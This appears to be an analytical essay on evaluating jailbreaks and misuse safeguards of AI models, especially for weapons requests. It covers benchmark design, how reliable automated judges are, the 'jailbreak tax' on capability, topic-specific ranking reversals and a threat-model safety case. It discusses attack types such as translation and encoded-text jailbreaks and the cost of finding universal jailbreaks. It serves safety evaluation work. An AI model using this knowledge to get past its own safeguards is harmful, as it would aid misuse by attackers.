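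Souly and colleagues' test set, StrongREJECT, avoids these problems by using specific questions with checkable answers. But none of its six categories (illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content) is devoted to weapons of mass destruction. The researchers also made the questions simple enough for moderately capable models to answer. A high score therefore shows that a jailbreak produces useful answers to fairly easy questions, but not whether it would do so for a difficult weapons project.

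*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) contains 179 prompts about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The prompts are meant to be "single-use", so that an answer would help only somebody who wanted to do harm. The paper contrasts them with a StrongREJECT request for a program that posts hate speech automatically. A program that posts innocent messages would be nearly identical, so an attacker could get most of the help by asking for that instead, and no developer would want a model to refuse.

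Harmful answers were harder to elicit with the requests in ClearHarm than with those in StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer or SORRY-Bench. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that many jailbreaks that looked very effective on existing sets were much less useful for extracting the more clearly harmful information ClearHarm asks for.

This is the most direct evidence that common tests exaggerate how well jailbreaks work for weapons, but it is thin. The post gives no success rates and doesn't name the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and the post mentions no expert review. ClearHarm's prompts are both more severe and less ambiguous than those in the other sets, so either difference could explain the result. Either way, on this evidence a StrongREJECT score can't stand in for a weapons score, at least for the jailbreaks tested.

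### Useless answers that count as successes

If a judge counts useless answers as successful jailbreaks, the test understates how well the system protects against misuse.

Souly and colleagues measured how common this error was in 2024. Five people rated 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers compared their ratings with those of several automated judges. A judge that searched for stock refusal phrases rated the average answer 0.48 higher than people did. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The StrongREJECT judge combines willingness with quality:

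score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Its average rating was within about 0.01 of the human one.

The choice of judge still matters as much in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues scored the translation attack at 96.0% by searching for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. But the judge with the StrongREJECT instructions wasn't always the strictest. It counted 37.3% of another attack's attempts as successes, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone can't establish which judge is wrong.

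Comparison with human labels shows that a lower jailbreak success rate isn't always the more accurate one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models made fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. If half the answers in a set were harmful, these error rates would produce a measured success rate of about 58% with the classifier and 3% or 4% with the least sensitive chat model.

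More careful judging helps. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. The best one, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks. On a harder set of 330 answers with no outright refusals, more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. (The team behind JADES also created the first of these sets, which could have favoured it, but it did best on the second set too.)

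For grave requests, the most important question is whether a judge's errors depend on the topic, as the MLCommons results suggested they might. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels in each domain. It missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber. False alarms were most common for chemical requests, at 7.6%.

These differences could change which jailbreaks count as universal. Suppose a jailbreak actually succeeds on 90% of requests in both cyber and biology. With those miss rates and almost no false alarms, it would appear to succeed on about 80% of cyber requests and 60% of biology requests, so it would pass the 75% threshold only for cyber. The miss rate may be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, whose answers are probably more complete, and the team did find universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the count for biology is likely to be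 too low relative to the count for cyber. The human labels may also contain errors, because the people who assigned them were experienced at testing models but were not biologists or chemists.

### The jailbreak tax

Answers to gravely harmful requests are hard to judge, partly because researchers have no answer key they could safely use. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder mathematics.

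The researchers induced refusals in three ways. They used the system prompt to tell some models not to answer questions on the topic, and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the math problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the calculations. A model might do worse on a reworded problem because the wording is strange, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions for comparison.

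They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured accuracy among the questions that the model answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91%, a relative drop that would leave accuracy at about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. How often an attack got an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On the reworded problems, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

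A benchmark that counts answers without checking whether they are correct would score all these attacks about equally. For catastrophic misuse, though, an attack that makes a model unable to do school arithmetic is much less worrying than one that leaves its abilities intact.

It is less clear how much the tax protects against grave requests. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which would be reassuring if it held for today's models. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's more capable models lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology, and used the best of ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with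 maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%.

The two studies' results may conflict because they used different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study, 19 disguised the text in a code, which weaker models often failed to decode. A stronger model can decode the text and still have capacity left to answer the question. The newer result is more relevant to catastrophic misuse because most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Models newer than Opus 4.6 probably lose even less performance when jailbroken.

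Averages can also hide the attacks that matter most. The automated jailbreak technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

That recommendation is sound, although the tax may be larger for real weapons work than for exam questions. Losses were greater on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test on a task that the model had to carry out in many steps, the average loss was 40%. Small losses can also add up. If a project had ten steps and a jailbreak reduced the chance of getting each one right by 7.7%, the chance of getting all ten right would fall by 55%, since

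1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55.

An attacker who could check each step and ask again would lose much less.

Both studies also used harmless questions. Bomb-themed arithmetic, for example, contains little that a model would withhold once it had started to answer. A model asked for real help with a weapon might comply only in part, by leaving out a step or staying vague, and neither study would detect this. The tax measures how much a jailbreak interferes with a model's abilities, so researchers can't use it to estimate how willing a jailbroken model is to help with a grave request.

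### Plain refusals that look like robustness

The errors described so far mostly make systems look weaker against severe misuse than they are. Tests that use severely harmful requests without a jailbreak can err the other way and overstate how well systems resist such misuse.

Timm and colleagues sent their chemistry and explosives requests both with and without jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, every model failed to provide harmful help on almost all of them. The models differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks, but an evaluator who sent only the plain requests would have concluded that they were about equally safe. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost about $58, while finding one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools would cost more than an estimated $14,000, if one exists.

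Very alarming requests can cause a milder version of the same error even when researchers use jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues avoided the most extreme scenarios, partly because safeguards may detect them more easily. Real attackers often need help with technical steps that sound much less alarming. A test that used only requests for help with mass murder could therefore overstate protection against an attacker who asks about one step at a time.

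### How two tests can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how a classifier for one topic can make a mild test rank two systems in the wrong order.

System A has careful refusal training and no classifier. System B has weaker refusal training and a classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful biology answers its model would otherwise give. An evaluator applies the same jailbreaks to both systems, first with requests about fraud and harassment and then with requests about a specific biological threat.

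| Share of jailbroken requests that get a harmful answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and harassment | 20% | 50% |
| Biological threat, refusal training alone | 30% | 60% |
| Biological threat, complete system | 30% | 3% |

System B fails two and a half times as often as System A on the mild test, but System A fails ten times as often as System B on the biological test. Someone who chose System A for its mild score would have picked the worse system for preventing a biological attack.

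Adding a few severe requests to the mild test doesn't solve the problem. If biology made up 10% of a combined benchmark, System A would score 21% and System B about 45%. Biology would have to make up more than 53% of the requests for System B to have the better average. Separate scores for each topic would show that System B does better on biology.

In the *FORTRESS* results, Claude Opus 4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on crime but better on weapons. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that the effectiveness of safeguards can vary hugely with the type of harmful request.

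A test with mild requests is more trustworthy when the systems have no defences for specific topics, as is the case for many open-weight models. Even then, the ranking of the systems can change with the topic. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two versions of a small open model and found that their ranking changed between harassment and cybercrime.

### Starting from a specific threat

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if researchers specify what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and what the attacker can do. A rate measured on fraud requests estimates the risk for fraud requests. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, an evaluator needs requests that a person planning one would make.

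*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer that wants to stop novices with little money from using an AI assistant to cause one kind of large-scale harm.

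Experts on the threat first write requests that represent the help such a novice would need. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, while the developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), so an evasive or broken answer scores low. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time needed to obtain another account. The result is a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.

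The next step converts time into risk. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests per day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those *r* requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days.

The yearly risk is then

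risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of effort, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this risk with the guarded assistant and subtracts the risk if the assistant did not exist. (The printed formula for a world with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which must be a misprint.)

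The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack takes 200 requests and a novice makes ten per day, so the requests take 20 days with an unguarded model. Completing them all gives a 20% chance of success. If the red team needs 40 extra days to get all 200 past the safeguards, the novice would need 60 days. Suppose also that ten people try each year, five of whom would persist for 20 days and only one for 60. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 1 per year to 0.2. If 0.05 attacks per year would succeed without any AI assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.15.

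The red team eventually got all 200 requests answered, so these safeguards would be a complete failure if judged by attack success rate. According to the risk estimate, however, they prevent most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That estimate depends on how much the safeguards delay attackers and how many people would give up, and a benchmark percentage doesn't include either factor.

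The method's weakness is that most of its inputs are unknown. Experts would have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. The model also assumes that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards are in place. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and suggest choosing cautious values, though they acknowledge that too much caution would produce false alarms. The method works best for threats that need many requests over weeks or months. If a few answers were enough, the developer might have no time to respond.

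The estimate can also become outdated suddenly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because *E*(*r*) may then fall almost to zero for everyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, with a commitment to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In their illustrative simulation, risk passed the limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared, but that figure depends on the same uncertain inputs.

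Writing representative requests is difficult too. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate each request in the more technical half of their set of 360 on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The experts disagreed on some of the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate ones. Neither this set nor the benchmark built from it measures whether a novice could use the answers.

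When a threat has too many routes for any set of requests to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a proxy request that should be especially easy to get answered, perhaps because it is close to legitimate work. If skilled testers can't get help with the proxy, they probably can't get help with the harder requests either. If they can, their success would be little evidence about the other requests. The method also requires evidence that the proxy is easier to get answered on the system being tested. A crime request would have been the wrong proxy for the Llama models in *FORTRESS*, which did worse on weapons requests.
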